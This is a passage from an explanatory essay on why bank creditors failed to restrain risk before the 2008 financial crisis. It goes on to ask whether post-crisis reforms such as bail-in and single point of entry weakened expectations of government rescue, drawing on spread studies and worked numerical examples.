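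Prices of BBB-rated subprime securities, which take losses before the AAA-rated ones, had started falling earlier in 2007. Holders of the BBB-rated securities evidently expected losses, but most investors seem to have thought the losses would stop before they reached the AAA-rated securities or the banks.

### From the first runs to the rescues

The main events of the next 15 months include those traced in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Governmental Rescues of "Too-Big-to-Fail" Financial Institutions* (2010).

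- **June and July 2007:** Two Bear Stearns hedge funds fail after losses on subprime securities. Moody's and Standard & Poor's downgrade more than 1,000 such securities.
- **August 9, 2007:** The French bank BNP Paribas stops withdrawals from three funds that hold subprime assets. Interbank rates jump, and central banks begin emergency lending.
- **September 14, 2007:** Depositors run on Northern Rock. The British government guarantees its deposits three days later.
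- **March 14–16, 2008:** Bear Stearns runs out of willing lenders, and JPMorgan Chase agrees to buy it with support from the Federal Reserve.
- **September 7:** The American government takes control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which own or guarantee much of the country's mortgage debt.
- **September 15:** Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy. Merrill Lynch has just agreed to sell itself to Bank of America.
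- **September 16:** The Federal Reserve agrees to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had sold default swaps on mortgage securities. A money market fund that holds Lehman's debt can no longer repay investors in full, which sets off a run on similar funds.
- **September 25:** Regulators close Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, after depositors withdraw $16.7 billion in about ten days. JPMorgan Chase takes over all its deposits, but not its bonds.
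- **October 3:** Congress authorizes up to $700 billion to support the financial system. Wells Fargo agrees to buy Wachovia, which had been close to failure.
- **October 14:** The Treasury announces that it will put up to $250 billion of capital into banks, and the FDIC offers to guarantee their new debt.

Stories.Finance's *Why Lehman Brothers Failed When It Did*, by a contributor to the official report on Lehman's bankruptcy, puts the firm's 2008 equity at $26 billion, against $639 billion of assets. A 4% fall in asset values would have wiped out that equity. Because Lehman constantly had to renew short-term loans, lenders' beliefs about its solvency mattered more than its actual solvency.

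### Did creditors expect a rescue?

Dewatripont and Freixas, in *The Crisis Aftermath* (2012), write that lenders relied on banks' reputation for safety and on a tradition of bailouts that had protected even uninsured creditors. This is convincing for the largest commercial banks, because they already borrowed more cheaply than smaller ones before the crisis and the rescue of Continental Illinois had set a precedent.

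The explanation that creditors expected government help is even more convincing for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. John Snow, a former Treasury secretary, told Congress in October 2008 that investors had traded the two companies' debt like the government's own (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *The Financial Crisis and the Role of Federal Regulators*, 2010). In each of these cases, creditors who counted on help were largely right.

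The evidence is much weaker for investment banks. When the major investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert failed in 1990, the American government let it go bankrupt. The IMF's estimate of investment banks' subsidy rose after the rescue of Bear Stearns, which also suggests that creditors had not been certain of help before it. The rescue may explain why some creditors kept lending to Lehman in the summer of 2008, but not why creditors had been so relaxed in 2006. Lehman's bondholders lost heavily. An auction in October 2008 to settle default swaps valued the bonds at less than 9 cents on the dollar.

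The spread formula from the previous section can be used to calculate how likely creditors must have thought a rescue was to accept a given spread. If they thought a bank had a 2% chance of becoming insolvent within a year and expected to lose 60% of their money without a rescue, they would accept a spread of 20 basis points only if they considered a rescue about 83% likely. It is plausible that creditors were this confident about Citigroup, but hard to believe that they were about Bear Stearns.

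Min raises a different objection, about timing. An uncertain guarantee should weaken creditors' response to risk both before and after a crisis begins. But creditors barely reacted until July 2007 and then reacted sharply, even though the guarantees had not changed.

This counts against expected rescues as the only explanation, but under the formula they could still have played a large part. Suppose creditors always put the chance of a rescue at 80%. If they raise their estimate of the yearly chance of insolvency from 0.5% to 10%, the spread rises from 6 basis points to 120. They expect a rescue as much as before, but they have noticed a danger they had missed.

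### Short-term lenders expected to leave first

*The Role of Demandable Debt in Structuring Optimal Banking Arrangements* (Charles Calomiris and Charles Kahn, 1991) gives the classic argument for why short-term debt should restrain banks. In their model, a banker may be tempted to steal the bank's money. Some depositors make the effort to monitor the banker and withdraw if they see trouble. Because the bank pays depositors in the order they arrive, those who monitor get their money back in full, which rewards their effort. The threat of withdrawals deters the banker from stealing, and if it fails, the withdrawals close the bank before it loses more.

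Investment banks before 2008 were a good test of this argument. Their short-term lenders were mostly professionals without deposit insurance, and many could withdraw their money overnight. Yet they kept renewing their loans as the firms grew, and stopped only when a firm was already in serious danger.

Markus Brunnermeier and Martin Oehmke showed in *The Maturity Rat Race* (2013) why creditors' ability to withdraw their money can weaken discipline. Suppose ten people each lend 10 to a bank whose assets will be worth either 120 or 90, with equal probability. If they all make long-term loans, each gets back 9 in the bad case, so each asks for 11 in the good case to break even on average.

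The bank then persuades one of them to lend overnight instead. This lender can withdraw its full 10 as soon as bad news arrives, so it doesn't charge for risk. The bank saves 1 in the good case, but in the bad case the other nine lenders share 80 instead of 81.

The bank has an incentive to repeat this with the next lender, and each time the remaining long-term lenders have more reason to shorten their own loans. Once everyone lends overnight, they can't all withdraw in full, because the bank has assets of 90 and debts of 100. By shortening their loans to protect themselves, the lenders have made the bank more fragile.

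Much of this overnight lending took the form of repurchase agreements, or repo. The borrower sells securities to the lender and agrees to buy them back, often the next day, for slightly more. The lender usually pays less than the securities are worth, and this discount is called a haircut. With a 2% haircut, a borrower can hold $100 of securities with $2 of its own money. If lenders raise the haircut to 10%, the same $2 supports only $20 of securities, and the borrower has to sell the other $80 or find new funding.

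Haircuts, the share of collateral's value that repo lenders will not lend against, could have limited leverage during the boom. Gary Gorton and Andrew Metrick, in *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo* (2012), found that the average haircut on a group of complex securities was zero in early 2007 and rose to nearly 50% in late 2008. They argued that the increase amounted to a run on the banking system, with higher haircuts taking the place of withdrawals.

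Their figures came from trades between dealers. Adam Copeland, Antoine Martin and Michael Walker later studied the tri-party market, in which a bank handles the collateral for both sides and money market funds do much of the lending. Haircuts there hardly changed in 2008, but lenders abruptly stopped lending to Lehman. This gave even less warning, because the price and terms of loans stayed about the same until lenders withdrew.

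Bear Stearns suffered the same kind of run. Its cash and easily sold assets fell from about $18 billion to $2 billion over four days in March 2008, and some lenders turned it away even when it offered safe collateral. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the other investment banks shared its weaknesses, including leverage and reliance on overnight funding.

Mark Roe, a legal scholar whom Min cites, argued that American bankruptcy law also gave repo lenders less reason to monitor borrowers. Most creditors of a bankrupt firm have to wait for a court, but repo lenders can sell their collateral at once.

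Collateral and the ability to withdraw quickly therefore explain repo lenders' behavior well, but they don't explain why holders of ten-year bonds were calm. Those bondholders couldn't demand early repayment, and each new overnight loan put them in a worse position.

**Commercial paper.** Commercial banks also built up leverage through conduits, separate companies that bought mortgages and other long-term assets. Conduits funded themselves with asset-backed commercial paper, debt that usually matured within days or weeks. The market for this paper had grown to about $1.3 trillion by July 2007. Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez studied conduits in *Securitization Without Risk Transfer* (2013).

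Banks generally promised to provide cash if investors stopped buying a conduit's commercial paper. They structured these promises to require at most about a tenth of the capital they would have needed to hold the assets directly. The banks still bore most of the risk, but their reported leverage hardly changed.

After August 9, 2007, investors refused to renew much of the conduits' commercial paper, and the amount outstanding fell by more than a third before the end of the year. The banks behind the conduits honored their promises and took most of the losses, so nearly all the investors got their money back. These investors had good reason to look at the bank behind a conduit instead of the conduit's mortgages. The bank's own creditors had more reason to worry, because the promises added to its risks.

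### Debt that nobody needed to examine

Tri Vi Dang, Gary Gorton and Bengt Holmström argue in *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises* (2012) that people use some kinds of debt much like money, and that this works best when nobody needs to investigate the debt. If one side of a trade might know more than the other, the less informed side has to worry about being cheated. Very safe debt avoids this problem because inside information about it is worth little.

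Suppose a security promises 100, but pays only 90 if its mortgages do very badly. If the chance of this is 1%, the security is worth 99.9. A buyer who could find out in advance whether it will pay in full would avoid a loss of 9.9 one time in a hundred, so the information is worth only about 0.1. If investigating costs 0.5, nobody will do it. If the chance of a bad outcome rises to 10%, the information is worth 0.9, more than it costs. Buyers who can't investigate may then refuse to trade, in case the seller knows the security will pay only 90.

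This explains why a market could be quiet for years and then suddenly freeze. American banking history offers some support. Min notes that before federal deposit insurance, groups of banks sometimes responded to a panic by ceasing to publish individual members' accounts and jointly backing one another's debts. Banks would hardly have wanted to hide the differences between members if depositors had been choosing carefully among them.

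Manuel Adelino's *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?* (2009) tested whether investors in mortgage securities looked beyond the ratings. Among securities rated below AAA, those with higher yields at issue later performed worse than others with the same rating, so buyers must have known something the rating did not reflect. Among AAA securities, yields did not predict performance. The theory predicts this pattern, since investigating was worthwhile only for the riskier securities.

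But investors can safely ignore the details only if the debt is safe. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. The rating agencies' customers were the firms that issued the securities, and Flannery (2008), in *The Subprime Crisis*, suggested that the volume of new business may have outweighed the value of a good reputation. Flannery also considered that the agencies may have made an honest mistake in their models.

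Investors eventually lost less than the downgrades suggested. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig calculated in 2018 that AAA-rated securities backed directly by home loans had lost an average of only about 2.3% by the end of 2013. Fear of hidden losses in these securities probably did more damage than the losses themselves. Securities built from the riskier slices of other mortgage securities lost far more.

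### Risks that nearly everyone underestimated

In *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (2012), Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny proposed that investors ignore some unlikely outcomes. Investors want safe assets, so banks create securities that are safe in every case investors consider. Banks sell too many of these securities because buyers don't demand a higher return for the risk they ignore. When news makes investors aware of that risk, they all try to sell at once.

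Some of the best evidence comes from Lehman's own mortgage analysts. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi et al., 2008) describes a Lehman report from August 2005 that estimated losses on subprime loans under several assumptions about house prices. In the worst case, which the analysts called a "meltdown" and gave a 5% probability, prices fell by 5% a year for three years and the loans lost about 17% of their value.

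Analysts understood the effects of falling house prices quite well, but they thought a large fall was very unlikely and didn't consider one as large as the eventual national drop of more than a quarter. Other investors typically absorbed losses of up to about a fifth of the mortgage pool before AAA holders lost anything, so AAA holders might have lost nothing even in the analysts' worst case.

People in the business also behaved as if they believed house prices would hold. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) compared the home purchases of managers who worked in mortgage securitization with those of lawyers and stock analysts outside it. The managers did not sell their homes before the crash, and many bought second homes or larger ones during the boom. Bank chief executives also kept most of their shares. According to Worth's *Lessons from the Fall*, Charles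 Prince, who ran Citigroup until late 2007, told investigators that a $40 billion holding of mortgage securities "would not in any way have excited my attention".

Some people did see the danger. Min mentions the economists Robert Shiller and Dean Baker, who warned about house prices, and the hedge-fund manager John Paulson, who began betting against mortgage securities in 2006. But Paulson's bets were so profitable because other investors insured those securities very cheaply.

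By early 2007 nobody could have overlooked subprime losses altogether. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that July that estimates ranged from $50 billion to $100 billion. The banking system could have absorbed losses of that size. The banks' creditors seem to have missed how much larger the losses could get, which banks would bear them, and how quickly other creditors would withdraw their money.

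A neglected risk is also hard to distinguish from a reasonable bet that turned out badly. Flannery warned that good information is not the same as perfect foresight, and one crisis can't show whether a 5% estimate of its probability was too low. Still, underestimating house-price risk explains why long-term bondholders, sellers of default swaps and shareholders were all calm at the same time, which the other theories don't explain. The FSA found that share prices had also "failed to indicate that risks were increasing".

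### Why banks did not reduce leverage themselves

Creditors' low estimates of risk kept borrowing cheap, but banks also had their own reasons to borrow so much. GAO's review of research describes one. Suppose an investment bank has assets of 100 and equity of 4, and wants to keep its leverage at 25 to 1. If its assets rise in value by 1%, its equity becomes 5 and its leverage falls to about 20. To get back to 25, it has to borrow and buy another 24 of assets. If its assets instead fall by 1%, it has to sell 24 of them, just when others may be selling too. Some investment banks even raised their leverage in good times, because their measured risk was low.

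Anat Admati, Peter DeMarzo, Martin Hellwig and Paul Pfleiderer explained in *The Leverage Ratchet Effect* (2018) why shareholders resist reducing leverage once a bank has a lot of debt. The main cause is debt overhang, described earlier, in which creditors receive part of the benefit of new equity. Admati and colleagues showed that shareholders may resist lower leverage even when it would make the whole firm more valuable, and may want to borrow more even when that would make the firm less valuable.

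Lehman's conduct fits this description. In January 2008 it raised its dividend and authorized new share buybacks, both of which use up equity. But many other banks raised capital. According to Flannery, American banks had lost $162 billion by May 2008 and raised $138 billion in new capital, though lenders and supervisors were already alarmed by then.

Shareholders' resistance helps explain why managers did not act sooner. It can't explain the creditors' behavior, because lenders who understood shareholders' incentives should have charged more or insisted on terms that limited further borrowing.

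### Did the theory of market discipline fail?

After the crisis, many regulators and economists concluded that market discipline had failed because it lacked the right conditions, such as better disclosure or a credible promise not to rescue creditors. Min argues that the theory itself was wrong, because conditions before 2008 were unusually good, especially in shadow banking. Shadow banks do much the same work as banks but raise their money in markets, outside most bank regulation. Their lenders were large institutions without deposit insurance, which had help judging risk from rating agencies, bond insurers and the prices of default swaps.

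Min argues that the theory of market discipline makes two mistakes. It relies mainly on holders of deposits, repo and commercial paper, who use these much like money and usually have no reason to investigate them. It also ignores shareholders, who pay close attention but may want more risk. Toronto-Dominion Bank's chief executive recalled that stock analysts called him an "idiot" when the bank left the market for complex securities in 2006. On this view, market discipline could encourage risk in a boom, when only shareholders are paying attention, and then make a downturn worse when frightened creditors start paying attention too.

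The argument works well for repo and commercial paper, but it does not explain Min's evidence on subordinated bonds and default swaps. These are not used as money, and their buyers and sellers should have been paying attention, but they were just as calm. Min also overstates how good the conditions for market discipline were, since banks' promises protected buyers of commercial paper and the law protected repo lenders. The distinction between money and investments is therefore only part of the explanation, and investors of nearly every kind also misjudged the risk.

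Flannery, who had studied market discipline for years, reached a less sweeping verdict at a conference on September 25 and 26, 2008, just as Washington Mutual failed. He proposed judging monitoring and influence separately at each stage, from making the loans to responding to losses. He called the verdict "pretty negative" but asked who had done better. He still favored using market information, but with more weight on share prices, because rescues would make bond prices less informative.

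Supervisors missed the danger before the crisis, as investors did. They had wanted market prices partly because investors might see risks that supervisors did not, but prices add little if both make the same mistake at the same time. Share prices had been no more useful than bond prices before the crisis, and the FSA concluded that "the primary constraint needs to come from regulation and supervision".

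On October 23, 2008, Alan Greenspan, who had led the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that people who had relied on lenders' self-interest to protect shareholders' equity, "myself especially", were in "a state of shocked disbelief". He called firms' monitoring of their counterparties a central pillar of financial markets and said it had failed.

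Greenspan's explanation combined several of the theories above. He said that investors accepted credit ratings uncritically, and that firms that packaged mortgages sold them too quickly to care about their quality. Risk models relied on data from only the previous two decades, which he described as a period of euphoria. He thought banks would have held much more capital if the models had included periods of stress.

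Henry Waxman, the committee's chairman, asked Greenspan whether his view of the world had turned out to be wrong. Greenspan agreed that he had found a "flaw" in it, but said he didn't know how significant or permanent it was. But he said he had been only "partially" wrong to oppose regulating derivatives, and that derivatives other than credit default swaps were working well.

His admission was at least as much about banks as about creditors, though it is often taken to be about creditors. He had presumed that banks were the best judges of how to protect their own shareholders. If a bank's managers misjudge its risks, outsiders who rely on the same ratings and the same two decades of data will probably misjudge them too.

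By April 2010, Greenspan had come to think that American banks had held too little capital for "40 to 50 years", as Gulino reported. He also doubted that regulators could predict crises, according to PBS's *Greenspan Defends Fed's Role in Run-Up to Crisis*. He therefore favored stricter requirements for capital and collateral, which can absorb losses that neither investors nor supervisors foresaw.

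## Did the reforms after 2008 make creditors more careful?

Since the 2008 crisis, the largest American banks have paid more to borrow than they did before at the same risk of insolvency. Their creditors seem less sure of a rescue but still consider one very likely, and one leading estimate puts the average chance at about 87%. In March 2023, the American government protected every depositor at two failed banks. The Swiss government spared most of Credit Suisse's creditors that month, but one group of bondholders lost everything.

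### What the reforms changed

When a giant bank was failing in 2008, a government could either rescue its creditors or let it go bankrupt, as the US did with Lehman Brothers. Reformers wanted a third option, in which some creditors would bear the losses while the bank's essential business carried on.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the FDIC power to take over a failing financial company if an ordinary bankruptcy would endanger the financial system. It also required large firms to write "living wills", plans for their own orderly failure. The FDIC then developed a strategy called single point of entry, in which only a bank's holding company fails, while the bank and the group's other businesses, such as a brokerage, keep running.

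Suppose a holding company owns a bank that has assets of 100 and owes its depositors and trading partners 85. The holding company's stake in the bank is worth 15, which it funded with 10 of its own bonds and 5 of equity. If the bank loses 8, the stake falls to 7, less than the 10 the holding company owes its bondholders. The FDIC takes over the holding company, wipes out its shareholders and gives its bondholders shares in a new company that owns the bank. The bondholders now have shares worth 7 in place of bonds worth 10. The bank still has assets of 92 against debts of 85, so its depositors have little reason to run.

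Imposing losses on creditors in this way is a bail-in, and it works only if the holding company has issued enough bonds. Since 2019, the Federal Reserve has required the most systemically important American banks to have equity and long-term debt worth at least 18% of their risk-weighted assets, plus extra buffers. The European Union's 2014 bail-in law generally requires shareholders and creditors to absorb losses equal to at least 8% of a bank's liabilities before the bank can get help from a fund that the industry pays for.

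Skeptics doubted that governments would keep to these plans. Anginer warned the Senate in 2014 that the Federal Reserve could still disguise a rescue as a lending program for a whole group of firms, and that Congress could change the law. Others worried that officially naming certain firms as systemically important would reassure their creditors. But the insurer MetLife sued to escape the label and General Electric shrank to avoid it, so both evidently expected it to cost them more than it saved.

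### Did the largest firms' spreads begin to follow risk?

*The End of Market Discipline?* (Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, 2022) is the most thorough American test of the reforms. They used monthly spreads from 1990 to 2020 on unsecured bonds issued by about 400 financial firms and 1,800 other companies. They tested whether spreads rose less with risk at the largest tenth of financial firms than at smaller ones, and whether the same was true of large companies outside finance. The second comparison, like those Santos made, accounts for the advantages that large companies have in any industry.

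Before 2012, a 10% increase in risk, measured by distance to default, raised spreads by 4.6% at the average financial firm but by only 0.85% at the largest ones. On a spread of 100 basis points, that is a rise of 4.6 basis points compared with less than 1. The ten largest firms had this advantage, but the next ten did not.

Acharya and colleagues tested two other effects of a guarantee. As a firm gets close to default, its bonds behave more like its shares because bondholders begin to share in its losses. An expected rescue should weaken that link and make it easier for a firm to take more risk without reducing its leverage. The table compares the largest financial firms with smaller ones.

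| | 1990–2011 | 2012–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Response of spreads to risk | Weaker | No weaker |
| Link between bond and share returns | Weaker | No clear difference |
| Ability to shift risk to others | Greater | No clear difference |

Comparing large financial firms with large companies in other industries gave similar results, except that the link between bond and share returns became stronger at the financial firms after 2012. The findings on spreads also held for other measures of risk, including volatility, credit ratings and the z-score.

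This is good evidence that the largest firms lost a special advantage in the bond market, but it doesn't show that creditors stopped expecting rescues, because the main test measures percentage changes in spreads. Under the earlier spread formula, a constant chance of rescue makes a spread smaller without changing its percentage response to risk. For example, if the chance of insolvency doubles from 1% to 2%, the spread doubles from 60 to 120 basis points without a guarantee, and from 12 to 24 with an 80% chance of rescue.

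The weak response before 2012 must therefore have had an additional cause. One possible cause is that part of the spread, such as a liquidity premium, does not depend on default risk. If that part is 30 basis points, the same doubling of risk raises the whole spread by 67% without a guarantee and by 29% with one. Another is that creditors became more confident of a rescue as a firm weakened. But if neither effect was large after 2012, a large guarantee could have remained without being detected by this test.

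The finding is also fairly recent. Anginer told the Senate in 2014 that Dodd-Frank had not significantly changed investors' expectations, and the same three researchers reached the same conclusion in a 2016 draft. Regulators introduced the reforms over several years, so a delayed effect is plausible. But the years after 2012 were mostly calm, and no giant bank failed, which would have tested what creditors believed.

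### From Bear Stearns to the pandemic

Acharya and colleagues also looked at how spreads moved in the days around events that could have changed investors' expectations of rescues. After the rescue of Bear Stearns in March 2008, spreads fell more at the largest financial firms than at smaller ones. After Lehman's bankruptcy, they rose over 100 basis points more at the largest firms than at smaller ones. When Congress approved the $700 billion rescue program that October, the largest firms again benefited most.

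The result did not change when the researchers accounted for whether a firm had declared direct exposure to Lehman in the weeks after the collapse. This check matters because Lehman's failure could have hurt large firms for other reasons, such as money that Lehman owed them. Ordinary advantages of size don't easily explain these sudden movements in both directions.

Even during the crisis, investors did not treat the debt of the largest firms as fully guaranteed. Sixteen companies had both bonds that the FDIC explicitly guaranteed and bonds that it did not. The guaranteed bonds had spreads about 90% lower than comparable unguaranteed bonds from the same company.

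The researchers repeated the analysis for the pandemic, when the government supported markets on a larger scale than in 2008. They examined four announcements in March and April 2020. Only the Federal Reserve's announcement on March 23 affected large and small financial firms differently, and that difference disappeared when they used large non-financial companies as a comparison. They concluded that investors no longer expected special treatment for large financial firms.

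Comparing banks with large non-financial companies could hide the help that banks received, because the Federal Reserve also said on March 23, 2020 that it would buy those companies' bonds. It is more convincing that the largest financial firms' spreads were no less sensitive to risk than other firms' spreads between March and June 2020. But no giant American bank was close to failure at the time, so creditors did not have to judge whether the government would impose losses on them.

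### How likely did creditors think a rescue was?

Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, tried to measure the expected chance of a rescue directly. They used a structural model, which starts with a bank's balance sheet and works out what its shares and debts should be worth. The 2019 version of Berndt, Duffie and Zhu's *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* sets out the main steps:

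1. A bank funds its assets with insured deposits, bonds and equity. The value of the assets rises and falls unpredictably, and the bank replaces maturing bonds at market prices.
2. Shareholders keep paying the bank's debts until the assets fall to a level at which it is no longer worth their while. The researchers calculate that level.
3. At that point, the government rescues the bank with probability π. It adds enough capital to restore the bonds to full value and takes all the shares. If there is no rescue, bondholders lose money through bankruptcy or a bail-in.
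4. The researchers infer the value and volatility of the bank's assets from its accounts and share price, and use them to calculate its distance to default. They allow for the fact that an expected rescue makes borrowing cheaper, which raises the share price.
5. They compare the bank's credit spread with what its distance to default would imply, after allowing for changes in the extra return that investors demand for default risk. If spreads are higher than before at the same distance, creditors must expect larger losses when the bank becomes insolvent.

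*Still too big to fail?* (American Economic Association, 2025) reports that the published study applied this approach to Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo from 2001 to 2023. Before the crisis, market prices implied about a 5% chance that the government would not rescue an insolvent bank. That chance rose to around 10% after the crisis and later reached as much as 20%. For a given risk of insolvency, wholesale borrowing became about 170% more expensive.

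These results are consistent. A 170% rise makes a cost 2.7 times as large, and the spread in the simple formula becomes 2.6 times as large if the chance of no rescue rises from 5% to 13%.

But Berndt and colleagues estimated that the average chance of rescue was still 87%, leaving a 13% chance of no rescue. For a bank with a 1% chance of insolvency and a 60% loss for unprotected creditors, the fall in the chance of rescue raises the spread from 3 basis points to about 8, compared with 60 without any guarantee. Creditors are much more careful than in 2007, when they were hardly careful at all, but on these figures they still charge only about an eighth of what they would without a guarantee. The rescue probabilities are inferred from market prices, so they are not literal forecasts.

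The direction in which the chance of a rescue changed is more certain than its level. In the 2019 version, the researchers could not estimate this chance both before and after the crisis, because they did not know exactly how much creditors would lose without a rescue. They instead assumed several values for the chance after the crisis and calculated what each implied about the chance before it. The table gives their results for the most systemically important American banks.

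| Assumed chance of rescue after the crisis | Implied chance before the crisis | Increase in the chance of no rescue |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67% | 2.1 times |
| 20% | 63% | 2.2 times |
| 10% | 56% | 2.0 times |
| 0% | 49% | 2.0 times |

In every case, the chance of no rescue roughly doubled. But Duffie (2020), in *Still Too Big to Fail?*, gave 20% as an example of the chance of rescue after Lehman, while the later paper's published estimate was 87%. The earlier figure could suggest that creditors had mostly stopped expecting rescues, but the later one implies that they still mostly expect them.

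### Were the guarantees weaker, or the banks riskier?

The same rise in spreads could mean that large banks had become riskier, as Natasha Sarin and Lawrence Summers argued in *Understanding Bank Risk through Market Measures* (2016). Banks reported much more capital than before the crisis, but market measures of risk, such as share price volatility, had not fallen as one would expect. Sarin and Summers thought the banks' franchises had lost value, partly because of new regulation. If a bank reports equity of 10 but investors value its shares at only 7, it has less protection against losses than its accounts suggest.

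The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, makes the simplest argument that guarantees have weakened. It points out that these banks' capital rose from $297 billion before the crisis to $997 billion, while the cost of insuring their debt roughly quadrupled between 2007 and 2022. Because the Forum assumes that more capital has made failure less likely, it concludes that creditors must expect larger losses if a bank does fail. The Forum has an interest in that conclusion, and Sarin and Summers offer a good reply by disputing that higher reported capital has made failure less likely.

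Berndt and colleagues' argument is less vulnerable to a loss of franchise value because they measure risk mainly with market prices. Such a loss lowers the share price, which shortens the distance to default. They found that creditors charged more even after allowing for the shorter distance. The loss of a guarantee could also explain part of the fall in share prices, since cheap borrowing benefits shareholders. Duffie estimated that this subsidy was worth about 31% of the largest banks' stock market value before the crisis.

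*Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads* (Falasconi, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether a bank's credit spread has risen because its assets have become worse or because creditors have become less confident of a rescue. If the assets have become worse, the bank's chance of default should rise too. If creditors have become less confident of a rescue, borrowing becomes more expensive and the bank has a reason to reduce its debt, so its chance of default falls even though its spread has risen.

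Falasconi estimated the chance of default from options on bank shares and compared it with credit default swap spreads. After 2010, the chance of default returned to its pre-crisis level, but spreads stayed high. This implied that creditors expected to lose about 30% of their money in a default for much of the 2010s, up from 10% before the crisis. Changes in trading conditions, such as how easily investors could trade options, did not explain the lasting increase.

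A fuller model then divided the average 34-basis-point rise in spreads into its causes:

| Cause | Effect on spreads, basis points |
|---|---|
| Creditors less confident of a rescue | +28 |
| Weaker bank fundamentals, such as poorer assets | +18 |
| Tighter regulation | −12 |
| Total | +34 |

Sarin and Summers seem to have been partly right about the banks' condition, but weaker guarantees mattered more. Falasconi estimated that the chance of rescue fell from about 94% before 2008 to 75% around the time of Dodd-Frank, stayed there through 2013 and then gradually recovered to about 85%. Berndt also estimated a chance above 80% in recent years, but found that confidence in a rescue fell further some time after the crisis instead of recovering. The two studies use similar market prices, so their agreement on the overall level is less reassuring than agreement between independent sources.

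Bail-in itself can also raise the spread on a holding company's bonds. Duffie (2013), in *Is There Still a Too-Big-To-Fail Subsidy?*, noted that single point of entry could increase these bondholders' losses, because they absorb losses from the whole group. A higher spread might then mean that the holding company's creditors had moved up in the order in which creditors take losses, while the chance of a rescue for the group as a whole could be unchanged.

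If investors had believed the FDIC's plan, they should have demanded higher yields on holding company bonds relative to bonds from the subsidiaries. A 2018 study by Gara Afonso, Michael Blank and João Santos, which Acharya and colleagues cite, found no change in this gap after the FDIC announced the plan. Afonso and colleagues concluded that investors remained skeptical. This makes it less likely that the order in which creditors would take losses explains the rise in spreads, but it also suggests that creditors did not expect the FDIC to follow its plan.

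### Bail-in bonds in Europe

The comparison is more direct in Europe, because the same bank may have some bonds that authorities can readily bail in and others that rank ahead of them. Lindstrom and Osborne (2020), cited by Acharya and colleagues, studied 37 European banks after regulators required them to issue bail-in bonds. They found that spreads became more sensitive to risk after the reforms. Senior bail-in bonds also paid more than comparable bonds not designed for bail-in, and their spreads responded more strongly to risk.

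Investors treated bail-in bonds differently from other bonds issued by the same bank, which is probably the clearest evidence that bail-in bonds made some investors pay attention. A change in the bank's condition affects both kinds of bond, so it can't easily explain the difference. But the comparison shows only that creditors thought bail-in bonds were more exposed to losses than the other bonds. They could still have thought a public rescue was the most likely outcome for both.

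In practice, European governments were inconsistent about imposing losses on bank creditors. In June 2017, authorities wiped out the shareholders and junior bondholders of Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank, and sold it to Santander for one euro. Later that month, Italy used public money to help close two banks in the Veneto region, and their senior bondholders lost nothing. Investors could reasonably conclude that junior debt was risky and that senior debt was much safer than the law implied.

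*Twelve years after the financial crisis* argues that resolving systemically important banks is still not viable, because bail-in and single point of entry lack political acceptance. The European Union also does not have enough money to keep a large bank funded during resolution. The bank would need that funding because a bail-in restores its capital but does not immediately give it cash to repay worried depositors and lenders.

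### What usually happens after a banking crisis

If American creditors did become more careful after 2008, their response was unusual. In *Banking Crises and Market Discipline* (2012), Elena Cubillas, Ana Rosa Fonseca and Francisco González studied banks in 66 countries around 79 banking crises and found that, on average, market discipline weakened after a crisis. It weakened most in countries where regulation and institutions had encouraged discipline before the crisis, and where governments were more accommodating in their response.

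Discipline declined most where it had been strongest, perhaps because creditors learn from rescues. Investors who have just seen a government rescue banks may doubt its promise never to do it again. Creditors who already expected a rescue would have learned little from one.

Large American banks were close to the other extreme before 2008. If their creditors already thought a rescue was about 95% likely, the rescues could hardly raise that expectation, but Lehman's failure and the later reforms could lower it. This would reconcile the two results, although countries in crisis differ in many other ways. The American studies cover only large banks or firms that issue traded bonds, so they don't show how discipline changed at the thousands of smaller banks.

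### Did more expensive borrowing make banks safer?

The evidence so far is mostly about monitoring. The reforms could also have restored creditors' influence over banks, because a bank that has to pay more to borrow when it takes more risk has a reason to take less.

According to Duffie, the loss of cheap funding made large banks much less willing to expand, and their total assets stopped growing rapidly after the crisis. Acharya and colleagues tested for risk-shifting by calculating a fair premium for guaranteeing each firm's debts and checking how much it rose when the firm's assets became more volatile. Before 2012, the premium rose more at the largest firms, which suggests that they did not reduce leverage enough to offset the extra risk. After 2012, it no longer rose more at the largest firms, though financial firms in general could still shift some risk to others.

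Regulators were raising capital requirements for the largest banks in the same years, so these findings can't show how much of the restraint came from creditors. Falasconi tries to separate the two effects with a model. In the model, weaker expectations of a rescue account for about 1.5 percentage points of a 3-point fall in banks' reliance on debt, and tighter regulation accounts for about 1.2 points.

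That would make creditors at least as important as regulators. But the model assumes that banks borrow less when borrowing becomes more expensive, so it can estimate the size of the response but doesn't test whether managers respond at all, a question that earlier research on influence found hard to answer. The estimate is mainly useful for showing that even a modest fall in expected support could matter for a bank that funds most of its assets with debt.

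### Guaranteeing every deposit in March 2023

The failures of SVB and Signature tested a different promise, a 1991 law's requirement that the FDIC resolve failed banks at the lowest cost. The law's systemic risk exception lets the Treasury Secretary waive this requirement to avoid serious harm to the economy, after consulting the President and if at least two-thirds of each of the FDIC and Federal Reserve boards recommend it.

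The Congressional Research Service counts six uses of the systemic risk exception. Five were in 2008 and 2009, when officials used it to help banks that were still open, including Citigroup. Dodd-Frank ended this by limiting the exception to banks in receivership, but officials can still use it to protect depositors at those banks.

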